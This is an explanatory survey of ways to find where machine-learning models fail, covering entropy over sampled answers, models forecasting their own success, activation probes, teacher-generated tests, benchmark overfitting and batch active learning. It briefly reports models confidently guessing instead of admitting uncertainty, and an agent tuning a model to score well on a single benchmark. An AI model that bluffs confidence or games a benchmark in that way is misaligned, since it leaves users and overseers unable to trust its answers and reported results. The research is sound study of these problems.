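A language model's probabilities are harder to use because its answers are strings of words. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but the model splits that answer's probability among them.

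One way to find likely errors is to sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, groups the answers by meaning before computing their entropy. Suppose ten answers to a question about Australia's capital all have different wording, but six mean Canberra and four mean Sydney. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.97. If all ten mean Canberra, the grouped entropy is 0.

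Sampling requires the model to generate ten answers instead of one. Disagreement among them can also be harmless, as when the model is asked to name any prime number. And if the model makes the same mistake every time, the samples will agree and sampling won't detect it.

Asking the model how likely it is to succeed takes fewer resources. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. More recent work has tested such predictions on programming tasks and with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

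In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they solved above those they failed. Estimates improved with capability among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models.

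The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine offers of work in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, and ran 512 of these sequences. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at predicting which tasks it would fail. GPT 4.1 barely changed and made roughly no profit. A system that collects training data would benefit little from caution like Sonnet's, because it has to identify which tasks to ask about.

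In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 software repairs and updated their forecasts after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

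*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made before and after the work on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model made the earlier forecasts and could read the code but not run or change it. Another copy made the later forecasts after reviewing the finished patch.

| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
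|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch seems to have made the ranking slightly worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model correctly identified the main risk beforehand and estimated a 45% chance of success. After reviewing the patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

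Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the forecasts. GPT's forecasts fell about equally for successful and failed patches, which improves calibration but not ranking. A simple statistical correction of the original forecasts calibrated them far better (an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30). Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on the failed patches, and AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, but this difference could be due to chance.

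Small models are worse at forecasting their own success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had three models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the forecasts were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 22 and 38 points for two models with nine billion parameters. On the harder benchmark, they were too high by 15, 24 and 41 points. For one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

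A good overall AUROC can also hide a weakness. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates two abilities that a single AUROC combines: telling hard tasks from easy ones, and telling failed attempts from successful attempts at the same task. In simulated household tasks, the stated confidence of an untrained agent built on a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.88 between tasks but only 0.65 between attempts at the same task. Counting the steps taken gave 0.75 between attempts. For deciding what data to collect, telling tasks apart is more useful because it shows which kinds of task need more examples.

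### Reading the model's internal activations

A third approach predicts errors before the model answers. As a language model reads a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the model will answer correctly.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a simple probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe is the difference between the model's average activations on trivia questions it answered correctly and on those it got wrong. A new question's score depends on how far its activations lie in that direction. The paper tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about which country a city is in, the probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.50 to 0.76 for stated confidence.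 As few as 160 labelled questions were enough to train a robust probe, so a team could label a small sample and then run the probe over a large unlabelled pool.

The same probes were close to useless on school mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. On new trivia questions, a classifier that saw only the text of the question beat the probe for five of the six models, but the probe had the advantage when the subject changed.

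Probes trained directly on mathematics do better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, got AUROCs above 0.7 for most of the models they tested. But when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting. Errors may generally become harder to predict during self-directed data collection, because each round of training should remove the most predictable ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that activations revealed more about how hard students find a problem than about how often the model solves it.

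A model's output probabilities are worth checking before training a probe. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did not, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, while the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.89. The gap tended to be smaller for invalid conclusions, but "yes" always scored higher. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Uncertainty sampling would have worked here without a probe, since the smallest gaps were mostly on questions the model got wrong. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008.

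### Confident errors

All these methods rely on the model's uncertainty, so they can miss errors the model makes confidently. If a model assigns 99% probability to a wrong label, and the same probability to thousands of correct ones, no formula applied to those probabilities can distinguish the error from the correct predictions.

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 photographs of road signs. The model is unsure about 10,000 of them and gets 2,000 of those wrong. It is 99% confident about the other 90,000 and gets 900 wrong. With 300 labels available, uncertainty sampling uses them all on the 10,000 photographs the model is unsure about, so it misses the 900 confident errors. Those 900 photographs might all show the same temporary sign, which the model misreads every time. Better calibration would not help, because the model's 1% error rate on the 90,000 already matches its 99% confidence.

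A committee helps only if its members make different mistakes. If none of them has trained on the temporary sign, they may all give 99% to the same wrong label, making the BALD score 0. Pascual and colleagues combined different kinds of model partly for this reason, but even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models made the same forecast of success or failure before starting on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the reviewers were told to look for bugs, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were right.

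Language models make confident errors even when they have the correct knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found highly certain wrong answers to questions where tests showed that the model had this knowledge. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers that models gave despite having the knowledge were highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods meant to address hallucinations, which it defines as confident wrong answers, and concluded that the methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty.

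In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common training and testing methods reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance.

Finding confident errors therefore requires information from outside the model. Random audits can supply it, but in the road-sign pool they would find only one error per 100 photographs that the model labelled confidently. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, turned the search into a paid challenge. People submitted cases that they expected a model to get wrong, and earned more for worse failures. They could use their own knowledge to submit cases that the training data lacked. Many of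 the confident errors were systematic blind spots rather than isolated mistakes.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) used this clustering to automate part of the search. The method groups similar inputs, queries an oracle (a source of correct labels, such as a person) about some of them, and uses the answers to decide where to search next. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works with any classifier.

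In the road-sign example, suppose the 90,000 confident photographs fall into 60 groups of 1,500, and one group contains all 900 errors. Labeling five photographs per group uses up the budget of 300 and should reveal about three errors, all in the same group. Another 300 labels spent on that group would find about 180 more, compared with about three from a random sample of the confident photographs. The gain depends on the grouping, because if the errors were spread evenly over all 60 groups, the search would do no better than random sampling. The search also can't find a type of sign that no camera has recorded, whereas a participant in *Beat the Machine* could submit one.

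*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. A program learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, such as "a red triangle with a dark figure means roadworks". Workers then see a rule and try to find an example that contradicts it. This is close to Angluin's equivalence query, except that the workers never have to confirm that a rule is correct. Since the rules only approximate the model, someone still has to run each exception through the model to check whether the model gets it wrong.

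## Diagnosing weaknesses with generated tests

Most of the methods described so far search inputs that somebody has already collected. If a failure occurs on one photograph in a million, a pool of 100,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. People or programs can create such cases instead. For instance, a language model can write new questions that resemble ones the system is known to get wrong.

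Generated tests also help explain a failure. Suppose a model reads "35%" on a poster as "39". The cause might be the percent sign, the small print or the digit 5, and each would require different training data. The pool may not contain the right comparisons, but a dozen new questions that vary one feature at a time can narrow down the cause.

Diagnosis usually follows a repeating cycle in which a program proposes tests, the model answers them, and a grader marks the answers. The program then groups the failures by likely cause and produces training data for each group. In recent systems, a larger language model often does everything except answer the tests.

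### A catalogue of weaknesses

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari et al., 2026) used this cycle to improve a model small enough to run on a phone. The student model has 460 million parameters and answers questions about images. Its teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion parameters. The researchers first trained the student on large general datasets so that the diagnosis would focus on weaknesses that ordinary data had not fixed.

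The teacher works from a weakness catalogue, which lists types of failure, each with a severity score and questions that trigger it. The researchers started the catalogue with 13 entries of their own, such as misreading small numbers. Each round has five steps.

1. Choose images. A program picks 21 images from 52 existing collections. It spreads 35% of its choices evenly and weights the rest towards collections on which the student has often failed.
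2. Propose tests. The teacher reads the catalogue and writes up to four questions about each image, aimed at the listed weaknesses. It adds the expected answer and the kind of person who might plausibly ask.
3. Answer. The student answers under the same conditions as in a benchmark test.
4. Grade. The teacher looks at the image again and marks each answer as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. An answer that repeats itself until it is cut off fails, even if it began correctly.
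5. Group. The teacher reads the 40 latest failures and rewrites the catalogue, merging, re-ranking or adding entries. A program counts the evidence for each entry from the full log, so the counts don't depend on the teacher's summary.

The next round starts from the revised catalogue. The entry on small numbers began as a general description and ended as a list of specific mistakes, such as reading "S$6" as "56", omitting percent signs and inventing digits on licence plates.

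Over 300 rounds, the teacher generated 18,148 questions, and the student wholly or partly failed 78% of those that were graded. Its error rate in ordinary use would be lower, because the teacher targeted weak spots. The teacher added 24 weaknesses to the original 13, including confusing a table's header with its data and writing gibberish in reply to simple sums. Eight of the 24 belonged to categories missing from the list Hashmi and colleagues started with. The researchers describe this as going beyond human priors, though one of the new categories was hallucination, a well-known fault of such models.

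All 24 weaknesses had appeared by round 51, and another 10,872 graded questions revealed no more. The student may have had few other weaknesses, or the teacher may have been unable to think of them or recognise them. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue can't include failures the teacher cannot detect. The teacher also wrote new questions about existing images, so the tests would still omit any type of scene that nobody had photographed.

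### From the catalogue to training data

To build training data, the researchers combined the catalogue with existing questions that the student got wrong and whose answers they trusted. For each question, the teacher wrote out the reasoning behind the known answer, reworded the question, or wrote a harder one about the same image. It then answered each new item several times without seeing the intended answer, and a program discarded items on which the answers disagreed. The researchers trained six copies of the student, each on a different area of weakness, and merged them into one model.

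As a control, they trained other copies on random sets of the same size. The table gives the scores of the best copy of each kind.

| Training | Documents and text | Perception | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the general datasets | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Random data | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
| Data aimed at failures | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |

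The control shows that the score for documents did not rise simply because the student trained on more data. In the other three areas, the targeted data beat random data by only 0.1 to 0.7 points and left the student about where it had started. The targeted sets contained reasoning written by a much larger teacher model. If the random sets held only ordinary examples, the gain on documents may have come more from the teacher's explanations than from the targeting. A fairer control would use teacher-written material about randomly chosen questions.

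The student's average over 17 benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3 during the project. Training on general data added 5.1 of those 7.4 points, and the targeted training and merging added 1.0.

The diagnosis was more useful for a fault that the benchmarks missed. The original model got stuck repeating itself on 4 of 395 prompts that call for long answers. After the merge it got stuck on 17, although its benchmark average had risen. Benchmark answers are too short for this kind of repetition to develop. The researchers collected pairs of the student's answers to the same prompt, one that finished normally and one that looped, and trained the student to prefer the first. After this training, only one of the 395 answers looped.

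### Checking that a weakness is real

Testing a model on fresh questions of the same kind can show whether a failure was a fluke. If the model fails 18 of 20, it probably has a systematic weakness, but if it fails only one, training data for that kind of question would be largely wasted. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) builds this check into a system that repairs small language models already in use.

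An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a log of the deployed model's answers, each marked pass or fail, with corrections. It groups the failures and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as failures caused by a badly written prompt. For each remaining group, it writes new inputs and runs them through the deployed model before building any training data. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the agent writes inputs near the boundary between them. If long inputs seem to be the problem, it takes short ones that the model handled correctly and lengthens them until the model fails.

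The agent then adds corrected versions of the failed tests to the training set, along with similar inputs that have a different correct answer. If the model has already been trained for the task, the agent also includes some of the old training data so that the model doesn't forget it.

In one trial, a model sorted 2,999 requests to an assistant into 30 types and got 453 wrong. It misclassified 40 questions about flight status, 39 of them as "time", apparently because many such questions begin with "how long". The agent built 1,254 training examples, and the model retrained on them got 450 of the 453 failures right, as well as 197 of a sample of 198 requests that the old model had handled correctly. One of the three remaining errors was due to the benchmark, which mislabeled a question about the weather as one about replacement bank cards. The agent added 17 examples to fix the other two,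 but accuracy on the 453 requests fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it went back to the model trained without them.

Atreja and colleagues summarise this trial as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. The training data also included corrected versions of those failures, so the result shows that the model learned the corrections, but not how well it would handle new requests.

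A fairer test used 572 mathematics questions kept out of training, some of them deliberately corrupted. Every method received correct answers for its training examples, so differences in label quality can't explain the results. The agent's model scored 72.2%, compared with 71.2% for a model trained only on clean questions and 68.5% for one trained on the logged questions plus random clean ones. The agent's lead over the clean-only model is about six questions and could be due to chance. The 68.5% model trained on corrupted questions that the agent filtered out, so filtering may explain much of the agent's lead over it.

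### When the data are not at fault

A systematic weakness can be unrelated to the training data. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a language model whose score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 47.3% to 25.1% after further training, while nearly all its other scores rose. An automated system might have responded by generating thousands of reasoning puzzles.

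The researchers instead read the model's responses. On the questions they checked, 69% of responses began with the correct answer, up from 50% before the extra training. But the model often kept writing after it had answered, in many cases starting an imaginary web page, and the scoring program rejected the result. The extra training had never taught the model to stop, because the training code skipped the marker at the end of each document. When the researchers restored training on that marker and changed nothing else, the BBH score rose to 66.4%. The data stayed the same, so it can't have been the main cause of the drop.

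### Combinations of operations

The same researchers also studied a model that was weak at mathematics, and this time the diagnosis led to new training data. The category "mathematics" is too broad to show what data to add, and a single wrong answer is weak evidence. So they had language models label each question with the operations needed to solve it, such as arithmetic, counting, setting up an equation or keeping track of several conditions. They compared accuracy across combinations of operations on 9,304 questions from three benchmarks.

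The model did much worse when questions combined arithmetic with tracking several conditions than when they needed only arithmetic. It correctly answered 74% of the arithmetic-only questions, 49% of all questions involving arithmetic, and about 24% of those that also required tracking several conditions.

Questions that require more operations are generally harder, so Li and colleagues tested whether some combinations lower accuracy by more than the sum of their operations' separate effects. Suppose a model gets 40% of counting questions right, 32% when the question also requires an equation (a relative fall of 20%), and 36% when it also requires a comparison (a fall of 10%). If the effects add up, accuracy with both should fall by 30%, to 28%. If it is 20% instead, a fall of 50%, the extra effect is the difference between the two falls, or −20 percentage points. In the real data, the extra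 effect was −42.7 points for counting with an equation and a comparison, and close to zero for most combinations centred on arithmetic.

Finding the combinations where errors occur doesn't prove that the combinations cause them, because those questions may also be longer or use more difficult concepts. Li and colleagues therefore treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test by training. They scored each combination's weakness by its error rate and by how much worse it was than its parts, giving less weight to combinations that appeared in few questions. They then drew a training set from synthetic exercises with the same kinds of label, favouring the combinations with the highest scores and using no exercise more than twice.

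The retrained model was tested on the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. With 128 attempts at each problem, the original model solved two of the 2025 problems and none from 2026. The retrained model solved eight from each year.

The researchers kept the training method and the amount of instruction data fixed, but these figures compare the model with its own starting point. The figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the weak combinations and how much came from practising any mathematics. Luck may also have contributed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses per problem would solve nearly four problems in 30 on average.

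### Correcting the answer key

Sometimes a model fails a test because the expected answer is wrong. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2025) deals with this problem in training Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to use tools, which are outside programs, such as a flight-booking service, that the model must call with the right details. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, simulated conversations that produced 28,000 examples of such calls.

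After a first round of training on these examples, the small model goes through its training set again. When its call differs from the label, the large model compares the two and determines whether the small model is wrong, the label is wrong, both are acceptable, or neither is. If the label is wrong, the small model's call replaces it. If neither is right, the example is dropped.

The large model then writes four new examples for each of the small model's errors, using the error and its corrected label as a pattern. The new examples keep the original difficulty but change the setting. For instance, if the small model left out the return date when booking a flight, a new example might require the check-out date for a hotel. The next round of training combines the new examples with the old errors, some questions that the small model answered correctly but with low confidence, and some unused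 examples from the original set.

After four rounds, the small model scored 74.9% on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool calls. The original Qwen3-8B scored 66.3%, and Qwen3-32B, which had written and judged the small model's data, scored 69.3%. A student can outscore its teacher partly because choosing the better of two calls can be easier than writing a correct one. The small model had already passed Qwen3-32B before diagnosis began, scoring 71.2% after a first round that used only the original simulated examples. The three rounds with diagnosis added 3.7 points. On a second benchmark, ACEBench, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 67.1% to 73.4%, but the researchers' comparison there does not include the 32B model.

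Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how the BFCL-v3 score changed.

| Training data | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| Without label correction | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| Without new examples based on errors | 71.5% | 73.1% |
| Old errors repeated in place of new examples | 72.4% | 73.4% |

Repeating the old errors keeps the amount of data the same, so quantity can't explain why the new examples helped. Writing new examples added 0.6 points over repetition in round 2 and 0.9 in round 3. Correcting the labels added 1.7 points in both rounds.

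### Wrong grades and unrealistic tests

Grading errors do more harm as a model improves. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 generated questions correctly, and the grader misjudges 5% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The grader will flag about 48 of the 50 real failures, but also about 48 correct answers, so half of the flagged answers are correct. If the model had answered 780 of the questions wrongly, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would be correct.

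Grading each answer several times removes random errors, but not errors that both the grader and the model that wrote the tests tend to miss. Waymo's Critic carries the same risk. LoopTool is especially exposed because the same model writes and judges the examples. If the small model's call matches a wrong label, the example never reaches the judge. Fixed rules check the form of each generated call, and the benchmark's own scoring program, rather than the judge, produces the final result.

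The other studies have partial safeguards. Hashmi and colleagues also used the teacher to grade some of the final benchmarks, so they regraded these with two OpenAI models. The student's lead over its strongest rival stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 points, which supports the final comparison, but the catalogue still depends on the teacher's verdicts. Atreja and colleagues let a human verdict override the automatic one and used known answers in their trial with assistant requests. Li and colleagues inspected samples of the operation labels by hand and revised the labelling instructions where they found mistakes.

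Even a correctly graded test can be unlike anything users ask. Hashmi and colleagues reduce this risk by using existing images and having the teacher name someone who might plausibly ask the question. Atreja and colleagues match the length of their training examples to the failed inputs, but their logs came from public benchmarks, some with artificial errors added, rather than from real customers. LoopTool's conversations were simulated, although some of the tools were real.

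Even realistic tests don't show how often a weakness affects users. The student's catalogue includes an entry on stem-and-leaf plots, a type of chart taught in schools. The teacher can write any number of questions about these plots, even if phone users never photograph one. A random audit sample of real requests would show which weaknesses are worth fixing first.

### Fitting the model to one benchmark

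Repeated testing on one benchmark can raise a model's score there without making it better elsewhere. *AutoTrainess* clearly runs this risk. Its agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small model on a single named benchmark. The agent tests new versions on that benchmark, reads 15 random answers, sorts the main failures into problems of data, training or formatting, and plans the next version. The average score over four models and seven benchmarks was 26.9, compared with 23.2 for the same agent without AutoTrainess's written instructions.

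The same benchmark guides the agent and provides its final score. Even if no test questions leak into the training data, picking the best-scoring of many versions favours lucky ones. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 50% and their scores vary independently, the highest score on a 200-question test will average about 57%.

Some gains may also be real but narrow. Two of the changes most often linked to improvement were choosing data that resembled the benchmark (8 of 26 uses) and altering the template around each question (7 of 31). These may teach a model the form of a test more than its subject. The agent also itself checks for leaked test questions.

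Testing on other material gives better protection. Li and colleagues diagnosed errors on three benchmarks and tested the remedy on AIME. Hashmi and colleagues chose among the trained copies using separate data rather than their 17 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on six benchmarks unrelated to tool calls, and its score rose on five and fell by 0.35 points on the other.

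## Choosing which examples to label on a limited budget

A search for likely errors usually finds more cases than annotators have time to label. In the road-sign example, there are 5,000 suspicious photographs, but annotators can label only 300. How many labels a good choice of examples can save depends on the task, and the saving is very large for one of the simplest tasks.

### How many labels a task needs

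In Cohn and colleagues' task, the learner searches for the point on a line where "no" turns into "yes". If it may be wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs (ε = 0.001), it needs on the order of 1/ε labels, or about a thousand, when it chooses points at random. It needs only about ten with binary search, which halves the remaining interval each time. Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that the learner doesn't have to construct its own points. It can collect about a thousand unlabelled ones, sort them and run the search on those. In a demonstration in MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, binary search gets close to the boundary in about 6 steps, while random choice takes nearly 100.

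The saving can vanish when the rules become only slightly more complex. Suppose "yes" covers one stretch of the line, with "no" on both sides. Dasgupta cuts the line into slices that each hold a fraction ε of the inputs (1,000 slices when ε is 0.001) and supposes that "yes" covers exactly one of them. A "no" rules out only the slice it came from, so a learner must query about 500 slices to have an even chance of finding the right one, whatever its strategy. But if "yes" covers 10% of the inputs, a learner needs only ten random labels on average to find a "yes", and about 20 more to locate the two edges of the stretch by binary search.

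Dasgupta generalises this into a lower bound. At any stage, some pairs of rules fit every label so far but differ from each other on more than ε of the inputs. The learner has to eliminate at least one rule from each pair. A good query does this for a large fraction of the pairs, whichever answer comes back. If no query in the pool is guaranteed to do it for more than a fraction ρ of them, the learner needs at least 1/ρ labels to learn some of the rules. For the single boundary, ρ is one half at every stage. For the thin slices, ρ is about ε, so the learner needs about 1/ε labels, which is no better than choosing at random.

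The disagreement coefficient is another measure of difficulty. Among all the rules that differ from the best rule on at most 1% of inputs, some share of inputs has at least one rule disagreeing with the best, and dividing that share by 1% gives a ratio. The coefficient is the largest such ratio as the 1% is varied. For a boundary on a line, the disputed inputs lie within 1% on either side, so they make up 2% of the total and the ratio is 2. If the best rule instead answers "no" everywhere, and a nearly correct rule can answer "yes" on a thin slice anywhere, together these rules disagree with it on every input. The ratio is then 100, and it grows as the 1% shrinks. A small coefficient makes a task easy because, as *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains, the learner can concentrate on the few examples that good classifiers disagree about.

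Wrong labels also reduce the saving. In a binary search, one wrong answer makes the learner discard the half that contains the boundary. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten answers are right only about 60% of the time. The learner can repeat its questions, but the inputs nearest the boundary, which are the most useful to ask about, are often also the hardest for people to label.

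For two decades, theorists could prove a gain over random labelling under general noise only in restricted cases, such as when the disagreement coefficient is small. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that every class of rules benefits. If even the best rule in the class makes some errors, the main term in the number of labels needed is the one for random labelling multiplied by a factor proportional to that rule's error rate. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of inputs, that means about a twentieth as many labels, up to a constant factor. Unlike the saving from binary search, this saving does not keep growing as the target error shrinks.

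None of this gives much guidance for neural networks, as Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*. A large network can fit all the existing labels and still give almost any label to a new input, so a learner that queried every input on which such networks could disagree would request labels for the whole pool. Practical methods therefore rely on the outputs and internal activations of the network that was actually trained.

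### Why the highest-scoring examples look alike

Binary search requests one label at a time, which is impractical for neural networks. Sener and Savarese (2017) explain in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single example has little effect on a network and that retraining after every label would take far too long. Teams therefore request labels in batches.

The obvious way to choose a batch, taking the 300 photographs with the highest uncertainty, can select many near-duplicates. If a car films a leaf-covered sign for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, the 300 frames are almost identical and get almost identical scores. They could fill the whole batch, even though one label would resolve the uncertainty about most of them.

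More accurate scores don't solve this. Sener and Savarese tested an idealised method that had access to every label in advance and favoured the images on which the network did worst. The method still did worse than random choice. When they mapped the images it selected, large parts of the dataset contained none of them.

### Core-set selection

A core-set is a small subset of a dataset that is nearly as good for training as the whole. Sener and Savarese look for one by spreading the labels out:

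1. Run the network over every photograph and record the activations of its final layer. These numbers place each photograph at a point in space, with similar photographs close together.
2. Measure the distance from each unlabelled photograph to the nearest labelled one.
3. Select the photograph with the greatest distance, and count it as labelled from then on.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the batch is full, then send it to the annotators.

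The largest gap this simple procedure leaves is at most twice as wide as the largest gap left by the best possible batch. Under certain assumptions, including that the network fits its training labels perfectly, the size of this gap limits how much worse the network can do on the full dataset than on the labelled part.

Always choosing the most distant photograph favours outliers, such as a picture taken with mud on the lens. Sener and Savarese therefore added an optimisation step that may leave up to one in 10,000 photographs uncovered. This step took about four minutes for a batch of 5,000 images, compared with two seconds for the simple procedure, and raised accuracy slightly. The full method beat every alternative they tried on three image-recognition tasks, though it was less effective on the task with 100 classes than on those with ten.

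### BADGE

Core-set selection ignores uncertainty, so it can select photographs for labeling that look unusual but the network already classifies correctly. Ash and colleagues designed BADGE (Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings) to account for both uncertainty and diversity.

For each photograph, BADGE assumes the network's most likely label is correct and calculates the gradient, which shows how training on that photograph would change the network's last layer. A long gradient means the network is uncertain. The gradient's direction depends on the predicted probabilities and on the network's internal representation of the photograph. The assumed label may be wrong, but Ash and colleagues prove that the true label would give a gradient at least as long, so BADGE never overestimates the size of a photograph's effect on the last layer.

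BADGE then draws one photograph at random. It draws each further photograph with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Short gradients lie near zero and therefore near each other, so BADGE rarely draws more than a few of them. Near-duplicates also have similar gradients, so once BADGE has drawn one, it is unlikely to draw the others.

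In a small example, a network chooses between a 30 and an 80 speed limit and predicts 30 for all six photographs in the pool. It represents each photograph by a two-number vector z. If p is the probability it gives to 30, the gradient is proportional to (1 − p)z.

| Photograph | p | z | (1 − p)z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign by day | 0.99 | (6, 8) | (0.06, 0.08) |
| Leaf-covered sign, frame 1 | 0.52 | (10, 0) | (4.8, 0) |
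| Leaf-covered sign, frame 2 | 0.53 | (10, 0) | (4.7, 0) |
| Leaf-covered sign, frame 3 | 0.54 | (10, 0) | (4.6, 0) |
| Sign at night | 0.60 | (0, 10) | (0, 4) |
| Older design | 0.98 | (−10, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |

The budget is three labels. Uncertainty sampling spends them all on the leaf-covered sign.

Suppose that all the photographs labelled so far show clean signs by day, at (6, 8). The older design is 17.9 away from them, a leaf-covered frame 8.9 and the night sign 6.3, so core-set selection puts one of each in the batch. This covers the pool well, but uses one label on the older design, which the network already predicts with 98% confidence.

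BADGE's first draw is random, and in a real pool it would probably be an easy photograph, so suppose it is the clean sign. The squared distance from its gradient is 20 to 23 for the leaf-covered frames, 15 for the night sign and less than 0.1 for the older design, so the next draw has an 81% chance of being a leaf-covered frame. If it is frame 1, the squared distances of frames 2 and 3 drop to 0.04 or less, and the night sign has a 99% chance of coming next. BADGE has then wasted one label on an easy photograph, which would hardly matter in a batch of 300.

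If the network is confidently wrong about the older design, though, only core-set selection selects examples that would reveal the error. BADGE tends to miss them, as uncertainty sampling does, because it computes each gradient as if the network's predicted label were correct, so a confident prediction has a small gradient even when it is wrong.

Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with random choice and five other methods across 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size, and BADGE generally did best. Margin sampling matched it with batches of 100 or 1,000 but fell behind with batches of 10,000, probably because larger batches can contain more near-duplicates. Core-set selection often did worse than random choice on harder data when the network was not convolutional (the type designed for images). In non-convolutional networks, closeness in the final layer may be a poor measure of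 whether two images are alike. Researchers are still working on how to balance diversity and usefulness. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents a Google algorithm that chooses subsets for both, with provable guarantees.

### Annotators who make mistakes

These methods treat every label as correct and equally expensive. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested active learning with labels from real people in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. For each of three datasets, they hired nine or ten freelancers on Upwork to label 3,000 texts. The workers' average accuracy was 79% on consumer complaints, 74% on news stories and 56% on the genres of film plots. They could decline to answer, and did so for 3% to 8% of the texts.

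The researchers priced each worker's labels from 1 to 10, with higher prices for more accurate workers. A round's budget of 100 could therefore buy 100 labels from the least accurate worker or ten from the most accurate. The researchers discarded any text that a worker had declined to label. If people mostly decline hard cases, this removes some of the examples that the algorithm searches for.

None of the eight selection methods tested was best on all three datasets. Methods that had several people label the same text tended to beat methods that picked the one best annotator for it. But one single-annotator method ranked in the top three on news stories and last on film plots.

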